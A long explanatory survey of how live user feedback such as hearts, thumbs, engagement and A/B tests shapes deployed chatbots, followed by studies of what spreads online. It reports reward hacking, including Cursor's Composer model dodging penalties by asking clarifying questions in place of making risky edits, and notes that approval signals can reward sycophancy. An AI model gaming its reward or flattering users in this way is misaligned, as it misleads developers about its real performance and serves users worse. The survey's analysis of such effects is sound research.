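# What live user feedback selects for in deployed language models

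## Ratings, usage data and how they change a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The company behind the chatbot trains the model further to give useful answers and keeps adjusting it after release. These adjustments require judgments about which answers are good. Hired annotators can supply those judgments, and so can the chatbot's millions of users, who react to answers for free.

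Live feedback is any signal from real users of a deployed chatbot that the company uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. It is useful because users usually know what they came for. But a log records a user's reaction without the reason for it, so a thumbs-up for a correct diagnosis of a software fault looks the same as a thumbs-up for a compliment. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which features of an answer get the most approval, and the answer depends a good deal on what companies record.

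### What companies record

Some signals are ratings, meaning deliberate reactions to one answer, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Others are engagement signals, meaning behaviour that a company takes as a sign of interest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta tried five signals for the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments on an answer, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Users also ask for regenerated answers, from which the company learns that the first answer did not satisfy them, but not what was wrong with it.

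Users rarely rate messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand receives a heart on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. To give one, the user has to press and hold the message and then pick the heart. Hearts are more common in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and users often give them as a warm end to a conversation. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows.

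*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the problem in a simple form. A user copies, likes or shares an answer only if the user approves of it and also bothers to act, so

P(signal) = P(approves) × P(acts, given approval).

Suppose that 60% of readers approve of a friendly farewell and 60% approve of a correct tax calculation. If one in ten of the approving readers leaves a heart on the farewell, but only one in a hundred does so on the calculation, the farewell gets ten times as many hearts. A missing reaction is just as hard to interpret, because the reader may have disliked the answer or may have liked it and moved on.

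Engagement signals are more common than ratings, since every user either continues or stops, but they are more ambiguous. If a user replies "no, that's wrong" within ten minutes, the message counts as interest under one signal, because the conversation continued, and as a complaint under another.

Return visits are the closest measure of what a company wants in the long run, but the hardest to trace to any single answer. Han and colleagues counted new Meta AI users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These estimates control for how much people used the chatbot that day, but they don't show whether well-liked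 answers brought people back or whether people who liked the product both rated generously and returned.

Consent settings also affect which conversations become training data. OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on conversations from business and developer accounts, as The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) explains, citing OpenAI's documentation.

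### From a signal to a changed model

Companies can't have users rate every answer a model produces during training, so they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then use its score in place of a human rating.

Han and colleagues built theirs from a million logged examples. Each held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label: 1 if the answer got a heart, 0 if it did not. They oversampled the rare hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. They then took a small language model and replaced its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training reduces the quantity

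−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where s is the label and p is the predicted probability of a heart. If a heart did arrive and the model had predicted 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; had it predicted 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. Over many examples the model picks up whatever in the wording and the context goes with hearts. (Because of the oversampling its scores serve to rank answers and do not give the real chance of a heart.)

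The engineers can then use the reward model to train the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to the same prompt and the engineers keep the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues used N = 4 and trained the chatbot on the winners over roughly 10,000 steps. Nie and colleagues added a minimum score and dropped any prompt whose best answer fell below it. If exclamation marks raise the score slightly, the winners will contain slightly more of them than the losers, and the next round will start from a chatbot that already uses more.

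Reinforcement learning also learns from the lower-rated responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. A company normally combines several rewards, such as helpfulness, safety and user approval, using fixed weights that strongly affect how the model behaves.

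A reward model is only reliable for answers that resemble those it learned from. Push the chatbot far enough and it may find odd answers that score well and that nobody likes. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise becomes

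reward(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty subtracts 2.3β from its score, so that score has to exceed those of the alternatives by enough to make up for the subtraction. The penalty slows every change, whether it is a useful new habit or flattery.

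Where reactions are plentiful, a company can do without the reward model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, shows programmers suggestions that they accept with the Tab key, and its system handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

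0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model thus learns when to keep quiet. The mathematics requires reactions to the current version, so Cursor put new versions in front of users throughout the day, with 1.5 to 2 hours for each round of release and data collection. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

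Written complaints contain more information than a numerical rating, and some training methods use it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants only YES or NO, gets a full sentence about water being wet, and objects. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of the original answer with and without the objection in its input. Training then lowers the probability of words that the objection made less likely and raises the probability of words that it made more likely.

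### Releasing the version that users prefer

Live feedback can also change a chatbot when no ratings are used in training. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions, compares their behaviour, and releases the version that does better. Random assignment means that a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the version, not from the kind of person who chose it.

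Nie and colleagues typically gave the new and the current model 10% of traffic each and compared them over a week on two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, averaged over the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The result is a percentage lift, 100 × (new ÷ current − 1). Depth alone could be misleading. If a new version drove away casual users, average engagement among the remaining users would rise even if nobody chatted more, but breadth would fall.

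Before release, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It released its April 2025 update partly because these results were favourable, but soon withdrew it. GitHub releases a new model for its coding assistant Copilot only when statistically significant gains hold up in real developers' work, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

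Testing candidate models on users and keeping the winner amounts to best-of-N sampling with whole models in place of answers. Each test chooses among only a few candidates, while a training run makes many thousands of small choices, so the selection pressure per round is probably much weaker. But it covers everything users respond to, including things no reward model has captured, and it accumulates when each winner becomes the base for the next version. Han and colleagues suggest also scoring candidates with their reward model before users see them, and holding back any that are predicted to lower the rate of hearts.

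### Annotators and users

The older source of judgments is paid annotators who follow written guidelines. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) described using such judgments to train models to write summaries. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that models trained with human feedback had become the default on the company's service for developers.

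An annotator typically sees two answers side by side and has to choose one. The reward model learns from these comparisons. If r is its score, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of two points means 88%. Meta's annotators also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote weak answers. Its engineers discarded pairs according to how far the answers differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favor those features. A user in an ordinary chat sees one answer and doesn't have to rate it.

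The case for using feedback from users is that annotators may not resemble the people they stand in for. Han and colleagues argue that real users have goals and values that guidelines written by researchers miss. Annotators also disagree with each other. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers for how engaging they were. A reward model that scores answers one at a time matched a randomly chosen annotator about 59% of the time before training on these judgments and at best 60% afterward. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

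The case for annotators is clearest with refusals. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should, so the model Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on a separate safety reward. Annotators working from guidelines can approve of an answer that the user would resent. GitHub moved further from user feedback by having a large reasoning model grade Copilot's edit suggestions against written criteria.

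### What users tell a chatbot in passing

Users give far more feedback in their messages than through the thumb buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, so it contains more tests and odd requests. In 109 conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, or asking for missing information.

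Feedback was common. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Praise was also the more doubtful signal, because it can reflect either good work or compliance with a request the chatbot should have refused. In both collections, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for going along with such requests, and in LMSYS many were trying to get it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, however, the praised answers also followed the best-written prompts, which is consistent with users thanking the chatbot for good work on a hard task.

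Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. Steering them towards praised answers and away from criticised ones gave mixed results. With the LMSYS data, Vicuna's score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint. With the WildChat data, training on the rewrites that used complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 6.86, compared with 6.38 for rewrites from scratch, but gave a lower WildBench score, 23.4 compared with 28.0. One explanation they offer is that a model that learns to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

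In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is of little use, which they attribute to how answers were graded. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to fix the errors. Feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. With real complaints, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when only the answer written with feedback fixed the real complaint, a model acting as judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

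The planted errors provide stronger evidence than the real complaints because the researchers knew what was wrong, and their automatic check agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. The experiment also tested repairing one answer, which is easier than training a model to do better on new questions. Only 48% of the real complaints passed a filter for relevance to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who wants a pasta recipe to be vegan, for example, has not found a fault in it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise, so their results support the use of specific complaints but provide no evidence for the value of simple approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart.

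### Who has documented it

Meta has published the fullest accounts of using feedback to train conversational chatbots. Its 2025 account describes using users' heart reactions as a direct reward. Its 2026 account of its social chatbots describes using predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation as secondary scores for picking training examples. OpenAI has confirmed using thumbs data as a reward in 2025. Much of the other recent documentation covers narrower products, where a user's reaction is easier to interpret.

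Tencent trains its code completion tool on what programmers end up writing. The system, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), treats the final code at the spot where the tool made a suggestion as the answer it should have given. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. On Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, a model that proposes search queries is updated daily through reinforcement learning from clicks. In a ten-day A/B test reported in *AIGQ* (2026), the updates raised the click rate. Another Alibaba team moved away from clicks for a new shopping assistant, as described in *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). They had too few clicks to train a reliable predictor, and they point out that a suggestion can attract clicks and still be misleading or impossible for the assistant to answer.

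Cursor has the shortest documented feedback cycle for a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026 the company described how it turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, checks the updated model against its test suites and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which the model's edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The team also caught Composer reward hacking. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits dropped until the engineers changed the reward.

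## What spreads online: studies of real posts and articles

Public evidence on what users reward in a chatbot is recent and scarce. Newspapers and social media platforms have counted shares for much longer, and researchers have used those counts to study which kinds of message are shared most. The studies below are observational. Researchers measured some feature of the wording or content of already published articles and posts, then checked whether messages with more of that feature got more shares.

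### Arousal

Psychologists distinguish an emotion's valence, or how pleasant it is, from its arousal, or how strongly it activates people. Awe is pleasant and anger is not, but both are high in arousal. Sadness and contentment are both low in arousal. Berger and Milkman (2011) reasoned in *What Makes Online Content Viral?* that because sharing takes action, high-arousal emotions should lead to more sharing whether or not they are pleasant.

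They tested this on New York Times articles. From the end of August to the end of November 2008, a program visited the paper's home page every 15 minutes and recorded 6,956 articles. It also recorded the list of articles readers had e-mailed most in the past 24 hours, and 20% of the articles made that list. Software counted positive and negative words, while human raters scored specific emotions. Three raters per emotion scored a random sample of 2,566 articles from 1 to 5. An article about Wall Street bonuses scored high on anger, a report of a patient cured of AIDS on awe, and Barack Obama's tribute to his late grandmother on sadness.

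Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety made the list more often, and sad articles less often. Articles one standard deviation higher in anger were roughly a third more likely to make the list. The increase for awe was slightly smaller, and sadness lowered the chances by about a sixth. Positive articles also did better than negative ones overall.

Placement could confound the results, since readers can't e-mail an article they never noticed. Berger and Milkman controlled for the time each article spent in each of seven regions of the home page, its page in the printed paper, the time of day it appeared and the fame of its author. They also controlled for how useful, interesting and surprising it was. Few later studies have had such good information on exposure. But the raters judged whole articles, so the anger may have come from the bonuses themselves rather than from how the reporter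 described them. The data also cover only one newspaper, during a financial crisis and a presidential election.

High arousal does not always make a post spread. In *Online propagation of emotions*, Nouri, Saraf and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million tweets and retweets after four celebrity suicides. Tweets expressing disgust spread fast, wide and for a long time. Fear is also high in arousal, but fearful tweets spread weakly. Angry tweets spread in quick bursts that soon faded, while joyful ones were rarer and lasted longer. Measuring spread over a few hours would therefore probably favour anger more than measuring it over a week.

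### Moral-emotional language

Some words, such as "shame" or "evil", carry both a moral judgement and an emotion. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) asked whether such words help political messages spread in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and checked them against two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. They classed the 159 entries found in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Another 329 were only moral ("duty") and 819 only emotional ("fear").

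Their model has the form

log(expected retweets) = a + b × (number of moral-emotional words) + other terms,

so each additional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by the same factor, e^b. Statisticians call this factor the incidence rate ratio, and a value of 1 means no association. It was 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, which averages to 20% more retweets per word. Two such words would go with 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as many. In absolute terms the gain is usually small, because at most 30% of the tweets on any of the three topics got even one retweet.

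Purely moral words made almost no difference to retweets, and purely emotional words went with 0% to 15% more retweets, depending on the topic. The estimates control for how many followers the author had, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video.

Whether positive or negative words did better also varied by topic. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets and positive words with no clear change. Opinion about same-sex marriage on Twitter was mostly favourable at the time, so positive words may have spread because they fitted what most readers already believed, an effect of belief consistency.

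Brady and colleagues estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. In tweets about gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents. The difference was inconclusive for same-sex marriage. But the researchers did not measure individual readers' beliefs, and people who share an author's politics are also more likely to see the tweet.

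The tweets support only half of the arousal theory. Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, 27% fewer on average. Angry words were associated with more retweets for tweets about climate change but fewer for tweets about same-sex marriage.

### A deliberately meaningless measure

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, first reproduced the 2017 results from the original data. They then applied the same dictionaries and kind of model to six other collections of tweets, 380,471 in all. To test how easily this method finds meaningless patterns, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. The table gives the factor by which expected sharing changed with each additional word or letter, before controls for the author's follower count and similar differences.

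| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02* | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89* | 1.00* |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01* | 0.89 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in two collections, less sharing in one, and neither more nor less in the other three. Only the COVID-19 and Mueller report collections had the information needed to add the original controls. With those controls, the factor stayed at 1.27 for the Mueller report but fell to 1.01 for COVID-19. The letters were associated with more sharing in four collections. In five of the six, they predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did on its own. The fuller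 model, which also used purely moral and purely emotional words, predicted sharing better than the letters did in four.

The letter Z is very unlikely to make people share a tweet, so something else must be correlated with both the letters and the sharing. Length is one possibility, since longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter and every kind of word. Burton and colleagues controlled for length in some of their analyses, but they did not identify the cause.

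They also showed that the result depends on the analyst's choices. For the three largest collections, they ran dozens of defensible versions of the model, varying the controls and leaving out the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. Depending on the collection and the version, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing, less sharing or no change. No rule exists for deciding which version is right. In a laboratory, a reaction time ten times the average is probably a mistake, but a tweet with 100,000 retweets is a real event, and dropping it removes what is being studied.

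The dictionaries are another weak point. A model built on them scored 83% at separating moral messages from others in #MeToo tweets, but 52% in a collection of hate speech. Chance would give a score of 50%.

### The reply and its limits

The defence of the original finding first appeared as an unreviewed manuscript. Tech Policy Press reported in April 2021 that the manuscript repeated the study on five newer controversies, including Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks. The published version is *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). The replication covered 849,266 messages, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient analysis. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. When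 they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million messages in total, the increase was 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association also appeared when the language model GPT-3.5 was used instead of dictionaries to identify moral-emotional content.

The pooled result is good evidence that the finding isn't limited to the tweets in the first study, although the estimate has fallen from 20% to 12%. It doesn't rule out confounding. Long tweets or committed audiences could produce the association in all 27 studies, and pooling would then only measure the same confounded relationship more precisely.

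The meaningless letter measure does not always work, however. In *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) used it to predict the share of hateful replies, rather than retweets, for 691,234 tweets by American politicians, television journalists and activists. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% to 21% higher odds of hate, while the letters had effects close to zero and gave a worse model. They controlled for word count and differences between authors, and had all the tweets each person wrote in a year. Their result suggests that, with better controls, the letters can stop being predictive while moral language remains so, but the same test would have to be run on retweets to know whether this holds for sharing.

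### Beyond Twitter

On Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, posts with more moral-emotional words get more reposts on some subjects and fewer on others. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events. They counted moral-emotional words per 100 characters, which adjusts for post length but makes their results hard to compare with studies that report a percentage per word. In posts about misconduct by police and other frontline officials, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. In disputes over education policy, the increase was 4%, and it disappeared when the researchers kept only one post from each user. In posts about gender-based violence, each additional word per 100 characters was associated with 16% fewer reposts.

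Li and colleagues suggest that moral language spreads best when readers can blame a particular person. This is plausible, but they sorted events into categories without asking readers whom they blamed. The three subjects also differ in many other ways. For example, Weibo may moderate posts that criticise institutions more strictly than posts that criticise one officer.

The choice of signal also matters on YouTube. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) studied 397,897 videos that 23 Korean and American news channels published in 2024. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a video condemned someone's morals, based on its title and preview image. The percentages below compare a probability of one with a probability of zero, so they are upper limits.

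| Country | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | +4% | +16% | +73% |
| United States | +94% | +128% | +204% |

In both countries the association was weakest for views and strongest for comments. Praise of others went with fewer comments. A company that picked videos by comments would therefore end up with more outrage than one that picked them by views. Park and colleagues compared videos within the same channel, month and weekday and controlled for length, but not for subject. A corruption scandal invites a condemning headline, but it would probably get a lot of comments under a neutral one too.

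### Novelty and accuracy

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. Each cascade in the study carried a story that fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. False stories reached more people than true ones and reached them faster, and users were 70% more likely to retweet them. The gap remained when the researchers removed automated accounts.

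To explain why false stories spread further, Vosoughi and colleagues compared the stories a sample of users retweeted with the tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from these earlier tweets, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Novelty is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not show whether, among equally false stories, the more novel ones spread further. Berger and Milkman provide more direct evidence. They found that articles raters considered surprising were more likely to reach the most e-mailed list, although the raters did not know what each reader had seen before.

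Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread through longer person-to-person chains than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, pointed out that large cascades tend to have longer chains regardless of content. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost vanished.

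A simple calculation shows how little is needed to produce the difference in size. Suppose that each tweet or retweet leads on average to R further retweets, with R below 1. The average cascade then contains

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

tweets. If R is 0.90, that makes 10, and if R is 0.95, it makes 20. A slightly more catching story can thus end up with twice the reach, and with longer chains as a by-product. The reanalysis leaves the main finding in place, that the false cascades were larger, but a large gap in reach no longer implies a large difference in how individual readers respond.

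The finding also does not cover news in general, because the data contain only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine. In the data, 82,605 cascades were false and 24,409 were true. Fact-checkers have little reason to examine an accurate report that nobody doubts, so the study compares false rumours with doubtful-sounding rumours that turned out to be true.

In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) scored the words in replies from the same cascades for eight emotions and for positive or negative tone. Replies to false rumours contained more words of fear, disgust and surprise, but false rumours spread further when the language was more positive. Compared with true rumours, a one-standard-deviation rise in positive tone went with 61% more users reached and a 38% longer life. True rumours spread further when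 the language was negative.

The results for single emotions do not fit well with the idea that false rumours spread because they are surprising. The researchers arranged the emotions in opposite pairs, such as anticipation and surprise, or anger and fear. False rumours had the greatest advantage over true ones when the replies expressed anticipation, anger or trust. True rumours had a smaller advantage when the replies expressed surprise, fear or disgust. So the emotions that were more common in replies to false rumours were not the ones associated with their wider spread. Replies are an awkward measure, though, because people write them after a rumour has started to spread, and a rumour that reaches a new audience will attract different replies.

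### A counterexample from COVID-19 research

Early in the pandemic, tweets about medical research spread further when they used positive words, so the findings on outrage and false rumours do not mean that negative messages generally spread further. Luo, Yang and Teo (2022), in *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, collected 243,567 tweets from January to May 2020 that linked to one of 8,612 scientific articles, and counted the retweets in the first week. Each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no measurable difference.

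Word counts are a crude measure of sentiment. The researchers list "positive" as a positive word and "lower" as a negative one, although a positive test is bad news and lower mortality is good news. But a second method, using a model trained to recognise the main emotion of a tweet, gave similar results. Joyful tweets got 26% more retweets than neutral ones and angry tweets got 20% fewer, while fear made no difference. Anger and fear are both high in arousal, so this is evidence against both a general arousal effect and a general preference for negative messages.

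Positive words had a clear effect only for preprints, articles that scientists post before other experts have reviewed them. For preprints, each positive word was associated with 18% more retweets. Typical positive words were "hope", "support" and "promise". The tweets that the model classed as joyful often reported that a drug seemed to work, so people may simply have been sharing good news.

Luo and colleagues could partly check this, because many tweets linked to the same preprint. When they compared only tweets about the same preprint, the figure for positive words fell from 18% to 8%. About half of the association therefore came from which preprints people wrote about, and the rest from how they wrote or who they were. Most of the Twitter studies could not make this correction. In Luo and colleagues' data, each additional word of any kind also went with about 5% more retweets, which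 makes length a more likely explanation for the result about the letters X, Y and Z.

### Exposure, algorithms and causes

The number of shares a message gets is the product of two things:

shares = people who saw it × chance that a person who saw it shares it.

A post's share count is the number of people who see it multiplied by the fraction who share it. Only the fraction concerns what readers prefer, and most of these studies observed only the share count. A dull post seen by 10,000 people and shared by 1% of them gets 100 shares, while a gripping post seen by 1,000 people and shared by 5% gets 50. Researchers usually use the author's follower count in place of the number of viewers, but many followers never see a given post, and people who don't follow the author may see it through others.

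The platform's algorithm also affects who sees what. If it promotes posts that get many early replies, and angry posts get more replies, angry posts will reach more people and collect more shares even if each reader is no more likely to share them. Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, compared about two million TikTok videos with 1.1 million Instagram posts from the American election year 2024. On TikTok, posts on abortion and immigration drew wide audiences although people made fewer of them, while on Instagram posts about the economy did better. TikTok's feed depends less on whom a user follows, which may explain part of the difference. But the two platforms also have different users, and researchers cannot use view counts to separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's tastes.

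Even without an algorithm, it is hard to separate the effect of a post's wording from the effect of its audience, because people tend to follow others like themselves. Climate activists write in moral terms and have followers who care about the climate, and those followers might share a plainly worded post just as often. Controlling for the number of followers doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for who they are.

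Regressions on observational data can mislead badly when relevant differences go unmeasured. Burton and colleagues cite a public health study in which standard methods made acne, headaches and even height look contagious among friends. To learn whether wording causes people to click or share, researchers have to randomize who sees which version, as they do in headline tests and controlled sharing experiments.

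## What people click and share when researchers control the message

### Headlines for the same story

Between 2013 and 2015 the website Upworthy, a pioneer of click-bait, ran thousands of headline tests on its visitors. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then picked the most promising to test. Each visitor saw one version at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same story and were shown to similar visitors, so neither the subject nor the audience can explain a difference in clicks. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they received the data.

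Robertson and colleagues used a dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 displays. But in the four tests they print as examples, the best headline got between 1.6 and 4.4 times as many clicks per display as the worst, so negative words are only a small part of why one headline beats another.

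One of those tests also shows a limit of the method. The winning headline described a rape at work and a boss who tries to silence the victim. The losing one was an appeal to readers who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. Only the winner contains a negative word, but it is also the only one that identifies the story's subject. Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not single words, so the tests show only which headline won. The estimate for negative words comes from comparing thousands of headlines that also differ in other ways. Robertson and colleagues could adjust for length and readability, but not for everything an editor changes.

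The results for individual emotions do not fit the arousal account, which predicts that anger and fear attract people more than sadness does. A headline one standard deviation higher in sad words had 0.7% higher odds of a click. The same increase in fear words went with 0.7% lower odds, and in joy words with 0.9% lower odds. Anger words made no measurable difference, and the confidence interval rules out an effect larger than about 0.3% in either direction. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that anger and fear would both raise clicks.

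However, Berger and Milkman proposed the arousal account to explain sharing, not clicking. Clicks are private, but people share what they want to be seen sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share than when they decide what to read. If so, a company that selects for clicks would end up with content that evokes different emotions than a company that selects for shares.

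A headline one standard deviation higher in moral words had about 2.4% lower odds of a click, a larger difference than the 1.5% gain for negative words. Negative words also helped less in headlines that contained moral ones. Most of the retweet studies would suggest the opposite. In an exploratory analysis, though, headlines that scored high on outrage or disapproval got more clicks. The researchers computed these scores by combining pairs of basic emotions.

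### Outrage and the decision to share

Outrage is a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, so it combines high arousal with moral judgement. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) tested whether outrage makes people more willing to share headlines. The researchers showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true or false, some chosen because they provoked a lot of outrage and others because they provoked little. Participants gave higher sharing ratings to the high-outrage headlines (a difference of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40). This difference was practically the same for true and false headlines, and there was no clear difference in sharing ratings between true and false headlines overall.

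McLoughlin and colleagues selected existing headlines without rewording them, so the outrageous headlines also covered different events from the others. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer to share outrageous stories. It doesn't show whether an angrier wording of the same story would spread further, which is what matters most when a person or model has to answer a given question.

Another 745 participants rated the headlines' accuracy. They could tell true from false, and outrage did not measurably change how well they did so. But this estimate is very imprecise, since the confidence interval for the effect of outrage (−0.38 to 0.68) includes an improvement as large as the average gap in ratings between true and false headlines (0.65).

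McLoughlin and colleagues also analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. Links to untrustworthy news sources drew more anger than links to trustworthy ones, even when the same users had posted both. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for untrustworthy sources. A platform that promotes outrage would therefore promote more misinformation, even if its users did not prefer falsehoods. On Facebook, people who had not opened a link shared it more often when it had more anger reactions. This could mean that people share outrageous links to take a stand and care less about the content, but the researchers saw similar associations for the other emotional reactions.

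### Novelty and belief consistency

Information can be new without being surprising, as when a committed supporter of a policy reads one more study in its favour. Vosoughi and colleagues had attributed the wide spread of false news to its novelty, partly because people replied to it with more surprise. Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) therefore varied novelty and belief consistency separately in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*.

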